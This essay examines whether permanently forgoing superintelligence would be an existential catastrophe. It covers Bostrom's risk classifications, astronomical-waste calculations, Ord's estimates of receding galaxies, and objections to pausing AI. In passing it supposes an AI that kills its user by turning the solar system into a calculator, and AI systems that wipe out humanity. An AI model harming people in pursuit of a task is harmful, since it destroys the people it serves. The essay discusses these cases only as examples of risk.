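# Never Building Superintelligence: Would It Permanently Diminish Humanity's Future?

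## What it means to forgo advanced AI forever

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Most writing about it concerns the danger of building it, but a smaller literature considers the possibility that humanity never does. Governments might ban it for good or keep renewing a halt they once called temporary, or people might decide they would rather live without it. Some philosophers and technologists hold that never building it would also be a disaster, in the same class as human extinction, because most of what the future could contain would never come about.

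The claim owes most to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In November 2023 he told Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". He thought all the paths to really great futures eventually lead through machine superintelligence. He had begun to worry that public alarm about AI would go too far. The subject might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it, and this might lead to a permanent ban, a "permafrost" in which the technology never arrives. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He also thought the world was still not worried enough about AI, and he wanted concern to rise slightly and then stop rising.

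Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which he gave Read at the start of that conversation, covers a permanent ban, though he did not explicitly call a ban that. Such a catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. Long-term potential means the best futures still open to humanity and its descendants. An asteroid that kills everyone would qualify, and so would a sufficiently bad world tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, even if billions of people went on living under it.

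### Pausing, giving up, and never being able to

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating every halt to AI as the same. A pause is meant to be a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI, such as a treaty that forbids training larger models for five years. An indefinite pause has no end date. It may last a decade or forever, and the people who sign up to it may disagree about which they want.

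Permanent relinquishment means never building superintelligence, by any route. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known opponents of building it, propose an indefinite pause instead. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their treaty would have unlimited duration, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the planet through it. People living in the five-hundredth year of a ban could not know whether it was a long pause or permanent, because that would depend on whether anyone built superintelligence later.

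An indefinite pause can also become permanent without anyone choosing that. In 2023, Bostrom worried that people would conclude they should wait a thousand years, and he doubted that civilisation would stay on track for that long. Synthetic biology might wipe out humanity, for instance, before anyone built advanced AI.

Superintelligence might also be impossible, or so hard to build that no civilisation could do it. In that case, humanity would lose nothing by banning it or by lifting the ban.

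Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a chemistry experiment about as well as professionals do. A ban on superintelligence need not cover AGI, although many people expect that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. Bostrom does not define either term precisely in his 2026 paper because, he says, his reasoning there does not depend on where the line is drawn. The distinction matters more here, because a world with AGI but no superintelligence would probably lose less than a world with neither.

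### Where a world without superintelligence fits

For two decades, Bostrom has held that existential disasters include more than extinction. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts them into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a society of beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. In a shriek, a posthuman world comes about but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value.

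A future without superintelligence, if it belongs on this list at all, is a crunch. Bostrom named a "misguided world government or another static social equilibrium" as one cause of a crunch. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible, and he gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a familiar example. The equilibrium does not require a world government. Bostrom noted that progress has stood still or gone backwards in many places for long stretches of history, and that many regions still struggle to build institutions that support growth. He listed "technological arrest" as a separate cause, in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult for humanity ever to achieve. Permanent relinquishment belongs under static social equilibrium because it would result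 from a ban that people impose, not from technical difficulty.

He thought all of this unlikely. He considered a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers to keep it in mind but not let it dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

Most later writers use the classification of existential risks from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He replaced the idea of posthumanity with technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible. A mature civilisation could, for example, send self-replicating probes to settle other star systems, redesign human biology, and build wholly artificial superintelligent minds. His four classes are human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;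 flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair; and subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

Bostrom describes three forms of permanent stagnation. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. Bostrom thinks anyone proposing such a scenario must explain why nobody rebuilds. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. This requires an unusual cause that is strong enough to bring down the whole world each time but too weak to kill everyone, and that can strike again however differently the next civilisation begins. In plateauing, progress levels off perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks further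 technological change, which is the closest thing in his scheme to a permanent ban on AI.

Two details in the 2013 paper change how the scheme applies to AI. First, Bostrom says in a note that a mature civilisation need not use all its technologies, as long as it could develop them quickly and easily if it decided to. A civilisation that has worked out how to build superintelligence safely but chooses not to may therefore count as mature. If it then wastes almost all of its opportunities, its failure is closer to a flawed realization than to stagnation. Second, Bostrom measures maturity against what can feasibly be achieved, so if superintelligence is impossible, humanity can reach maturity without it and has missed nothing. On the 2002 list, by contrast, an insurmountable technical barrier still counts as a crunch.

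| How humanity comes to lack superintelligence | 2002 classification | 2013 classification |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that later ends | No existential disaster | No existential catastrophe |
| A stable regime that blocks it for good | Crunch (world government or static equilibrium) | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) |
| A collapse during a pause, with no recovery | Crunch (for example, through resource depletion) | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) |
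| A standing ability to build it that nobody ever uses | Crunch, if nobody becomes posthuman | Possibly maturity; at worst a flawed realization |
| Physical impossibility | Crunch (technological arrest), if posthumanity depends on it | No loss, since the feasible maximum is lower |

### "Drastic" and "permanent"

In Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, a "drastic" loss is measured against the future humanity could have had, not against today's world. People under a permanent ban might therefore be richer, healthier and more peaceful than anyone now alive and still be living after an existential catastrophe. Bostrom sets no numerical threshold. The nearest he comes is to describe a "dismal" outcome as one that realises only a small part of the value otherwise within reach. If humanity could achieve half of the best possible future without superintelligence, the loss would be enormous,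 but people could dispute whether it was "drastic". There would be little room for dispute if humanity could achieve only a thousandth. Bostrom applies the same comparison elsewhere, and suggests that permanently ruling out any deep change to human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

A loss is permanent if the lost chance never returns while anyone is left to take it. Many terrible events would not meet that standard. Bostrom told Read that a total collapse of today's civilisation might not be an existential catastrophe, since another civilisation might rise hundreds or thousands of years later, and that a true existential catastrophe needs "some sort of indefinite longevity". In 2002 he classed a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided that it passed, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. A permanent loss also need not last literally forever. He describes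 recurrent collapse as a very long run of cycles that ends in human extinction before anyone reaches maturity.

How long a pause must last to permanently diminish humanity's future depends on whose future counts. Bostrom observed in 2002 that if a good future must include many of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a "shriek", one of his categories of existential risk. He left open whether a good future should be defined that way. A pause of one lifetime would cause permanent loss under that definition, but not under the usual one, which includes all of humanity's descendants.

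The label doesn't settle whether the outcome is bad, either. Bostrom writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad", because one such catastrophe might, for example, prevent a worse one. He also notes that the criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, so whether humanity has stagnated is a question about technology, not value. A critic can accept that a permanent ban would be permanent stagnation and still deny that anything terrible has happened.

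### Relinquishment as a proposal

The case against giving up AI forever developed partly in reply to Bill Joy, who wanted to give up much more than AI. In October 1999 Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, he predicted that by 2029 engineers would be able to mass-produce computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day. The following spring he expanded the talk into a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in which he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. He called his remedy relinquishment: people should stop developing the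 technologies that are too dangerous, even if that meant not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More, a philosopher and leading figure in the extropian movement, which sought to overcome human limits through technology, accused Joy of ignoring the people who had already thought hard about these technologies and called his ideas on relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil also published a response. He was willing to give up narrow lines of work, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but rejected broad relinquishment because he expected it to drive research underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation.

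Bostrom had discussed these matters with Joy, but in his 2002 paper he agreed with the critics on feasibility. He wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. He wanted superintelligence early because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", and it could help with other dangers.

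An opponent of relinquishment cannot fully maintain both that a ban on advanced AI is unrealistic and that it would cost humanity its future. If no ban on a lucrative technology can hold, somebody will break it sooner or later, and humanity will not lose its future to it. If a ban can hold forever, relinquishment is not unrealistic, and the question becomes whether it would be a good thing. In 2002 Bostrom relied mainly on the first objection. By 2023, when he spoke of a permafrost, he had begun to worry about the second.

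### The argument in four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. A future of very great value is open to humanity.
2. Humanity can reach that future, or anything close to it, only by building superintelligence.
3. The loss of that future counts morally, and counts heavily.
4. If humanity forgoes superintelligence, it forgoes it permanently.

It follows that forgoing superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, and a bad one. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that the loss would be drastic, and premise 4 that it would be permanent. Premise 3 is meant to show that a catastrophe of this kind would be bad.

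The support for premise 1 comes from astronomy. The reachable universe holds an immense quantity of energy and matter that nobody is using. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" gave its name to the value lost while those resources go unused, and it describes suns lighting and heating empty rooms. The size of the loss depends on physics and on what the resources would be used for.

Premise 2 is not true by definition, though it can look that way because Bostrom's mature civilisation is one that could build superintelligent minds. A civilisation unable to build them falls short of maturity, but that does not show that most of the future's value depends on them. People without superintelligence might still cure diseases, settle other planets and live well for a billion years. How close this would come to the best possible future is an open question about both technology and value.

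Premise 3 depends on which lives matter. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so a century with ten billion happy people is better than a century with one billion equally happy people. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter. The nine billion extra people would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off without them. Someone who holds this view can accept the loss of vast numbers of possible descendants and still care a great deal that a ban leaves living people to age and die.

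Premise 4 holds only if some mechanism keeps the ban in place. The strongest candidate is lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that it lasts for millions of years or more. Bostrom's 2013 example is a regime that makes its own overthrow impossible by using ubiquitous surveillance and controlling people's brains with drugs or other chemicals. But he also observes that a plateau is more likely to end, in either maturity or collapse, over longer periods.

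The four premises alone don't give a reason to build superintelligence now, because that decision also depends on two kinds of risk. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Transition risk is the one-off chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it does so by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. According to a note in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom first drew the distinction in his 2014 book, where he used the term "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord later supplied the term "transition risk".

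Let *V* be the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, *W* the value of a future in which nobody ever builds it, and *p* the transition risk, and count a catastrophe as worth nothing. Building has a higher expected value than never building when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *W*, that is, when *p* is less than 1 − *W*/*V*. If a future without superintelligence is worth a tenth as much, building is better at any transition risk below 90 per cent. This doesn't justify recklessness, because it compares only building now with never building. If people can wait, and *p* falls while they do, waiting may be better than both. Background risk lowers *W* and makes each year of waiting more dangerous, so it strengthens the case for building, and for building sooner.

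Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that caution does more harm than good. To defend this, they must show that building advanced AI soon is best, not just that never building it would be terrible. Writers disagree about who holds this position. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for accelerationism and describes how it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom does argue in the paper that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But he considers only the interests of people now alive, setting aside future generations, and under many of his assumptions he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

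## How much would be lost, and why delay costs far less

The accelerationist case for hurry depends on a late start losing a great deal of value, but delaying superintelligence may lose far less than never building it. Bostrom worked out both losses in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper about advanced technology and space settlement in general, not AI in particular. Most of the paper is written from the total utilitarian view, but the final part is about people already alive and is more favourable to speed.

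### Counting the lives

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which our own belongs, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposes that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could build a planet-sized computer beside each star and run simulated human minds on it. He borrows an estimate that one such computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Typical estimates for a human brain are 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and he thinks that simulating surroundings realistic enough for ordinary experience would add little. The rest is arithmetic:

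1. One star could run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once.
2. The whole supercluster could run 10²⁵ × 10¹³ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
3. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives.
4. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs roughly 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom meant this as a lower bound. Milan Ćirković had speculated in 2002 that the supercluster loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives per century, based on how fast its usable energy runs down. Bostrom set that figure aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all of this energy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

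For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans. If about 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10¹³ potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. He thinks it matters that these numbers are huge, not what their exact values are.

The gap between the two versions does matter, though, for how much would be lost by never building superintelligence. They differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, entirely because one assumes that minds can run on computers. If people under a permanent ban settled every star in the supercluster but never ran a mind on a machine, they would still, by this way of counting, forgo all but a quadrillionth of the value. If interstellar travel turned out to be impossible, the total would shrink by a factor of 10¹³, but the 10²⁵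 simulated minds around the Sun would still far outnumber any population that Earth could feed. Running minds on computers therefore adds more to the total than settling other stars does.

The calculation rests on three assumptions about value. The first is that the extra lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide at least minimally good conditions. The second is that a person's welfare counts for no less because many other happy people exist. The third is that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. He points out that plenty of people who aren't utilitarians accept all this. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty more than pleasure will also find that leaving galaxies empty wastes an enormous amount of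 value.

### A late start against no start

Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care more about whether the galaxies are ever settled than about how soon. A laboratory that brought settlement forward by one second would add over ten trillion lives even on the cautious count, and he remarks that few charitable causes could match that. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

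He doesn't show the working, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose a settled future would produce value at a steady rate for *T* years and that its end date is fixed. Humanity has a probability *P* of reaching that future if it hurries. If it waits *d* years, the probability rises by Δ, but the future is *d* years shorter. Waiting is better when (*P* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) is greater than *PT*, or when *d* is less than *T*Δ/(*P* + Δ). If *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the longest acceptable delay is at least a billion divided by a hundred, or 10 million years, because *P* + Δ can't exceed 1. If humanity's chance after the wait is 50%, the longest acceptable delay is 20 million years. A longer future raises it further.

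The same assumptions let us estimate the loss from a pause and from permanent relinquishment. The table uses the biological version of the count. Its last row is based on humanity staying on Earth with ten billion people for the whole billion years.

| What happens | Lives lost | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 10²¹ | One part in 10⁹ |
| Ten-year pause | 10²² | One part in 10⁸ |
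| Delay of a century | 10²³ | One part in 10⁷ |
| Delay of 10 million years | 10²⁸ | One per cent |
| Humanity never leaves Earth | About 10³⁰ | All but one part in 10¹³ |

A ten-year pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by even a millionth of a percentage point. Permanently giving up superintelligence would lose a hundred million times as much as the pause, provided that it also means never settling space. That is an empirical claim, and nothing in the 2003 paper supports it, because Bostrom compared early settlement with late settlement and with none.

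*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this reasoning against accelerationists who appeal to humanity's future in space. It argues that if a year's delay means losing one galaxy and extinction means losing the whole cosmos, people who care about cosmic stakes should develop AI slowly and reduce the risk to a negligible level, for example below 0.001 per cent per century. This works against accelerationists, but it doesn't support a permanent ban, which would also lose the cosmos.

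On the total view, if there were nothing else to weigh, humanity should keep postponing superintelligence for as long as each extra year lowers the transition risk by more than about one part in a billion. Even a one-off risk of 0.001 per cent would justify waiting ten thousand years if the wait removed it. But waiting has dangers of its own. A background risk of one in a million per year, for instance, would cause an expected loss a thousand times larger than the loss from the delay itself.

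Another danger is that the pause never ends. Let *p* be the transition risk without a pause, *p′* the risk after one, *q* the probability that the pause becomes permanent, *T* the length of the future, and *d* the length of the pause. If permanent relinquishment is worth almost nothing and background risk is left out, pausing is better when (1 − *q*)(1 − *p′*)(*T* − *d*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*T*. Suppose the transition risk today is 10 per cent and the pause lasts ten years. If the pause is certain to end, almost any reduction in risk justifies it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it must reduce the transition risk to below about 9.1 per cent to be worthwhile. If *T* is a billion years, even a one-in-a-million chance of permanence loses a hundred times as much expected value as the ten-year delay. Someone who accepts the total view therefore has little reason to oppose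 a pause because of the lost time. The stronger objections are that the pause might last forever or might not make AI any safer.

These sums also treat an AI catastrophe as the loss of everything. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against using Bostrom's paper to oppose faster AI, and a common objection of this kind is that AI systems that killed humanity might settle the galaxies themselves. It is very uncertain whether their civilisation would be worth anything, but suppose it would be worth nine-tenths as much as a human one. A percentage point of risk reduction would then be worth about a million years of delay instead of 10 million, and a ten-year pause would need to cut the risk by one part in ten million to be worthwhile. So the case for delay holds even on a very generous view of what might replace us. The case against never building gets stronger,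 because on this view even a failed transition leaves far more value behind than a permanent ban.

### When the end date moves

Bostrom calculates the loss from delay by assuming that the future ends on a date that delay cannot change, so each year lost at the start is lost permanently. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord shows how much depends on this assumption. If humanity's end has an outside cause, such as the stars burning out, then reaching each stage of progress a year earlier adds a year at the highest stage. But if progress itself brings the end closer, then speeding it up brings forward both the best period and the end. In the version published by Forethought, a research organisation, he compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

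The model can also be applied in reverse, to work out what a delay would lose. If humanity's end comes at a fixed time, a ten-year pause loses ten years at the peak. If the end moves along with progress, the pause loses nothing and adds ten years of life at today's quality. Ord thinks the case for advancing progress is not secure, because we know too little about which kind of end to expect. Permanent relinquishment comes out badly either way, because humanity never reaches the later and better stages.

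In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also argues that the value of reaching each stage earlier doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, whereas the value of avoiding extinction does. Ten extra years at the peak are worth the same whether the peak lasts a million years or a trillion. So as estimates of the future's length grow, the share of its value lost to a pause shrinks, while the share lost to relinquishment stays close to the whole. A head start would be worth much more if value kept rising exponentially until the very end, but Ord thinks such growth is unlikely to last over the very long run.

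### The galaxies that slip away each year

We can also use astronomy to estimate the loss from delay. The universe's expansion is speeding up, so light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. He estimates that this region, which he calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius, measured against the background of galaxies, is shrinking by about one light year per year.

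The boundary of the reachable universe is standard cosmology. The entry on the expanding universe in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, which is also Ord's figure. Redshift measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here. Most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image from the Hubble Space Telescope, already lie beyond the boundary, so we can see them as they were long ago but no spacecraft will ever reach them.

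The share lost each year follows from the geometry. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a sphere that shrinks by one light year in 16.5 billion loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume, or roughly one part in 5 billion. In galaxies, that is about three a year. For longer delays, Ord gives these losses:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
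| 1 million years | About 0.02% |
| 10 million years | About 0.2% |
| 100 million years | About 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% |
| 10 billion years | About 80% |
| 150 billion years | About 99.9999997% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. A civilisation that waited that long would have missed nearly everything, so the last row is the closest astronomical estimate of what would be lost by never building superintelligence.

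Ord sees no real cause to rush. By his figures, a ten-year pause loses about 30 galaxies, or one part in 500 million, a fifth of the one part in 100 million from the billion-year sum. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. He had made the same argument a year earlier in *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), writing that losing whole galaxies might tempt people to hurry, but "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters".

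The share of galaxies lost matters more than the number because deciding whether to wait means comparing two astronomical losses. We would lose some galaxies by waiting and all of them in the catastrophe that waiting might prevent, so the size of a galaxy cancels out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a pause that achieves nothing. On the total view, losing 30 galaxies for no gain is a terrible waste, however small the fraction.

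Pablo and Leo, two editors of an online encyclopedia entry on astronomical waste, give a rougher reason to think that delay would lose only a small fraction of the cosmos's potential. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so if natural processes were destroying that potential at much more than one part in 10 billion per year, little would be left by now. This rate is presumed rather than measured, but it is within a factor of two of Ord's figure.

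Delay might waste even less than these numbers suggest, because a star that nobody uses this century will still have most of its mass in the next. In calculating his rate of loss per second, Bostrom counts unused starlight as lives permanently lost. Ord notes that stars will radiate away less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. If engineers could release a decent fraction of the rest, for example by dropping matter into black holes, the starlight that escapes before they arrive would hardly matter. Computing also takes less energy in a colder universe. In some 500 billion years, when the universe has expanded a trillionfold, the same energy might power a trillion times as much computation. A civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as possible might therefore collect its fuel early and save it for later. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware might never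 work at such temperatures, and some physicists have questioned the strategy.

His estimates also depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, never changes. If the expansion turned out not to be accelerating, there would be no finite limit on the galaxies a civilisation could reach, and waiting would not put them out of reach. If dark energy grew stronger over time, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time. Measurements when he wrote were consistent with the standard model but could not exclude the alternatives. The speed of travel has surprisingly little effect on the proportion of reachable matter lost by waiting. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but a given delay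 would put about the same proportion of it out of reach.

### Losses between nothing and everything

Bostrom's argument compares a future that has almost all its value with one that has none. In 2013 Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that the size of the future makes it overwhelmingly important to shape it well, but not that reducing existential risk must be the best way to do so. He argued that people can also change the world's development trajectory, meaning the broad course of events over the long run, in ways short of catastrophe.

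Beckstead points out that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so a little later, so his work mainly sped things up. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been a different document if other men had written it, and it became hard to change once in force. Beckstead's adjusted argument replaces the goal of minimising existential risk with that of making such path-dependent features of the far future go as well as possible. He counts preventing extinction as one extreme case. He also observes that a problem's size is only a weak reason to work on it first, because a smaller problem may be much easier to solve.

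The adjustment doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion about speed, but it does change how much a pause might lose. The time lost in a ten-year pause is worth one part in 10⁸ of the future's value. If the institutions that enforce the pause made the whole future better or worse by one part in a million, that effect would be a hundred times larger. A treaty that helped governments learn to cooperate might improve everything that came after, while one that required mass surveillance might do lasting harm. Nobody can measure such effects to one part in a million, so the figure for lost time, though probably right, is a poor guide to the total effect of any real pause.

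Beckstead's adjustment raises the possibility that permanently relinquishing superintelligence would lose only part of the future's value. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many such partial losses. He thought the concept works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best course over time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this sharp division. For example, different groups may end up controlling different shares of the resources, and some may use theirs well while others waste them, so that the future as a whole is neither superb nor worthless. If that is right, a world without superintelligence could also fall somewhere in between, and a defender of the claim has to estimate how much value it would keep rather than assume it would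 keep none.

### Four assumptions under test

In a 2023 essay against an indefinite pause on AI, Matthew Barnett objected to the astronomical waste argument, which holds that a small reduction in risk outweighs any loss from delay. He found the argument plausible up to a point but thought that people worried about AI gave it far too much weight, and he identified four assumptions behind it. The claim that never building superintelligence would be a disaster depends on the same assumptions, so each of his objections could affect both claims.

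The first assumption is that value is linear in resources, so that two galaxies are twice as good as one. If each extra galaxy adds less than the one before, the loss from permanent relinquishment can be much smaller. Suppose value rose with the logarithm of the population. A settled supercluster of 10²³ people would score 23 and an Earth of 10¹⁰ people 10, so humanity would keep about 43 per cent of the value by staying at home. Building superintelligence beats never building it at almost any transition risk under the linear count, but only at a risk below about 57 per cent under the logarithmic one. If value has a ceiling, the loss could be smaller still. None of this makes a case for hurrying to reach the galaxies, because losing a few to delay matters even less when people already have plenty.

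Bostrom anticipated this objection in 2003. He granted that part of what is good, such as diversity, might grow more slowly as the population rises, but argued that his conclusion requires only that some significant part keep growing in proportion to resources. As resources increase, that part eventually outweighs the part that levels off. The objection therefore has much more force against someone who thinks all value has diminishing returns than against someone who thinks only some of it does.

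Barnett next challenges the assumption that living people are replaceable. Taken strictly, the argument implies that it would not be bad if everyone alive died painlessly and a different civilisation immediately took over their work. Most people would recoil from that. Giving extra weight to people alive today makes delay worse, since some of them will die before medicine improves, and this is where Bostrom's person-affecting conclusions differ from his total-view ones. The extra weight doesn't reduce the loss from never building superintelligence, because the lost galaxies still count and the deaths of living people are added to them. Only leaving possible people out of the sum altogether removes the astronomical loss, and on that view a halt that outlasts everyone now alive is about as bad as one that never ends.

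Barnett thinks the third assumption, that delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation would be, is empirically weak. He argues that if millennia of cultural and biological evolution would leave the value of civilisation unchanged, it is hard to see why anyone should worry so much about giving AI the right values. If human values are fragile, a long delay could corrupt them just as a badly designed machine could. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's 10-million-year figure, since humans would hardly be the same species after that long. It can matter even for a short pause. If drift made the future 1 per cent worse for every century of waiting, a ten-year pause would make it 0.1 per cent worse, which is 100,000 times the loss from the delay itself.

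But a century of reflection might improve people's values, and Ord considers it unclear whether drift would generally be for the better or the worse. He also points out that a civilisation spread across galaxies would face value drift for billions of years. If values would drift a long way after people built superintelligence and settled the stars, then the future lost to a permanent ban would be less valuable by today's standards. People who think superintelligence could keep values stable can reject this conclusion, but they would then have to worry that it might preserve the wrong values.

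The last assumption, that later welfare counts the same as earlier welfare, makes the most difference. At a discount rate of 1 per cent per year, a constant stream of value that lasts forever is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years of it. Never reaching that stream would still be the largest of the losses considered, but it would be ten million times smaller than the loss of a billion undiscounted years. A ten-year pause would lose nearly 10 per cent of the stream's value, instead of one part in 10⁸ without discounting. Of the four objections, only discounting makes a decade's delay look like a large relative loss without appealing to the interests of people alive today or to changes in their values.

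Discounting also removes the stars from the calculation almost completely. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is 50 million light years away, so settlers would need at least about 50 million years to reach it. At 1 per cent per year, the value of a life lived on arrival would be multiplied by a fraction with over 200,000 zeros after the decimal point, and no number of stars makes up for that. Bostrom says that his argument can tolerate some discounting. That is true at rates near one part in a billion per year, which would reduce the value of those distant lives by only about 5 per cent, but not at anything like the rates that economists use for public projects. Many philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later, since a person's suffering is no less bad for happening in another century. But someone who does discount at ordinary rates can't easily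 cite the lost galaxies as a reason to oppose a ban.

Barnett's own essay has this problem. Besides attacking the four assumptions, he warns that a pause might end up preventing advanced AI forever, and he finds it odd that people who care about existential risk would push for a policy that could permanently curtail civilisation. This criticism is fair to opponents who accept the astronomical argument. But readers who accept his objections to linear value and zero discounting have much less reason to be alarmed by that permanent loss, and would have to oppose a permanent ban mainly because of its effects on people in the next few generations.

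## Whether humanity's potential depends on superintelligence

A permanent ban on superintelligence would keep humanity from settling the stars only if people could not settle them without it, and Bostrom's 2003 calculations do not establish whether they could. The case for calling a ban a catastrophe therefore depends on how badly humanity needs superintelligence, and people who say humanity needs it can mean quite different things.

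People who say that humanity's potential depends on superintelligence may mean that no great future is possible without it, because human minds and weaker machines could never make the necessary discoveries. They may mean that people would eventually reach such a future without it but take far longer. Or they may mean that people could reach it in principle but would probably destroy themselves or die out first.

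Premise 2 holds that *only* superintelligence will do, so it isn't enough for the argument to show that people would be slower without it. By the estimates already given, a delay of ten million years loses about 0.2 per cent of the reachable galaxies, or 1 per cent of a future that lasts a billion years. If people without superintelligence needed ten million years to do what it could have done in a century, almost the whole future would still be open to them. The claim about survival does support a large loss, but only in expectation. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of lasting with superintelligence and a 30 per cent chance without it, forgoing it would lose two-thirds of the expected value. Whether the gap is that large depends on the dangers humanity faces from other causes, not on what people can invent.

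Slowness can turn into impossibility, though. If discovery slows down enough, the stars will burn out before anyone makes the discoveries that matter.

### The invention that makes the others

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so people would never need to invent anything else. Most arguments that humanity's potential depends on superintelligence derive from this one. Bostrom's 2026 paper applies it to medicine, arguing that superintelligence could cure all diseases, regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's destroys, kill every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restore worn joints and arteries to a youthful state.

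Bostrom's argument is mostly about speed. Later in the paper, he allows that effective anti-ageing treatments might come from AI that falls short of AGI, or from medical progress without AI, and he finds this more plausible if AGI is several decades away. This is much weaker than his 2023 remark that all the paths to really great futures lead through machine superintelligence. His argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because it concerns only people now alive, who wouldn't live to benefit from a cure that took ten thousand years.

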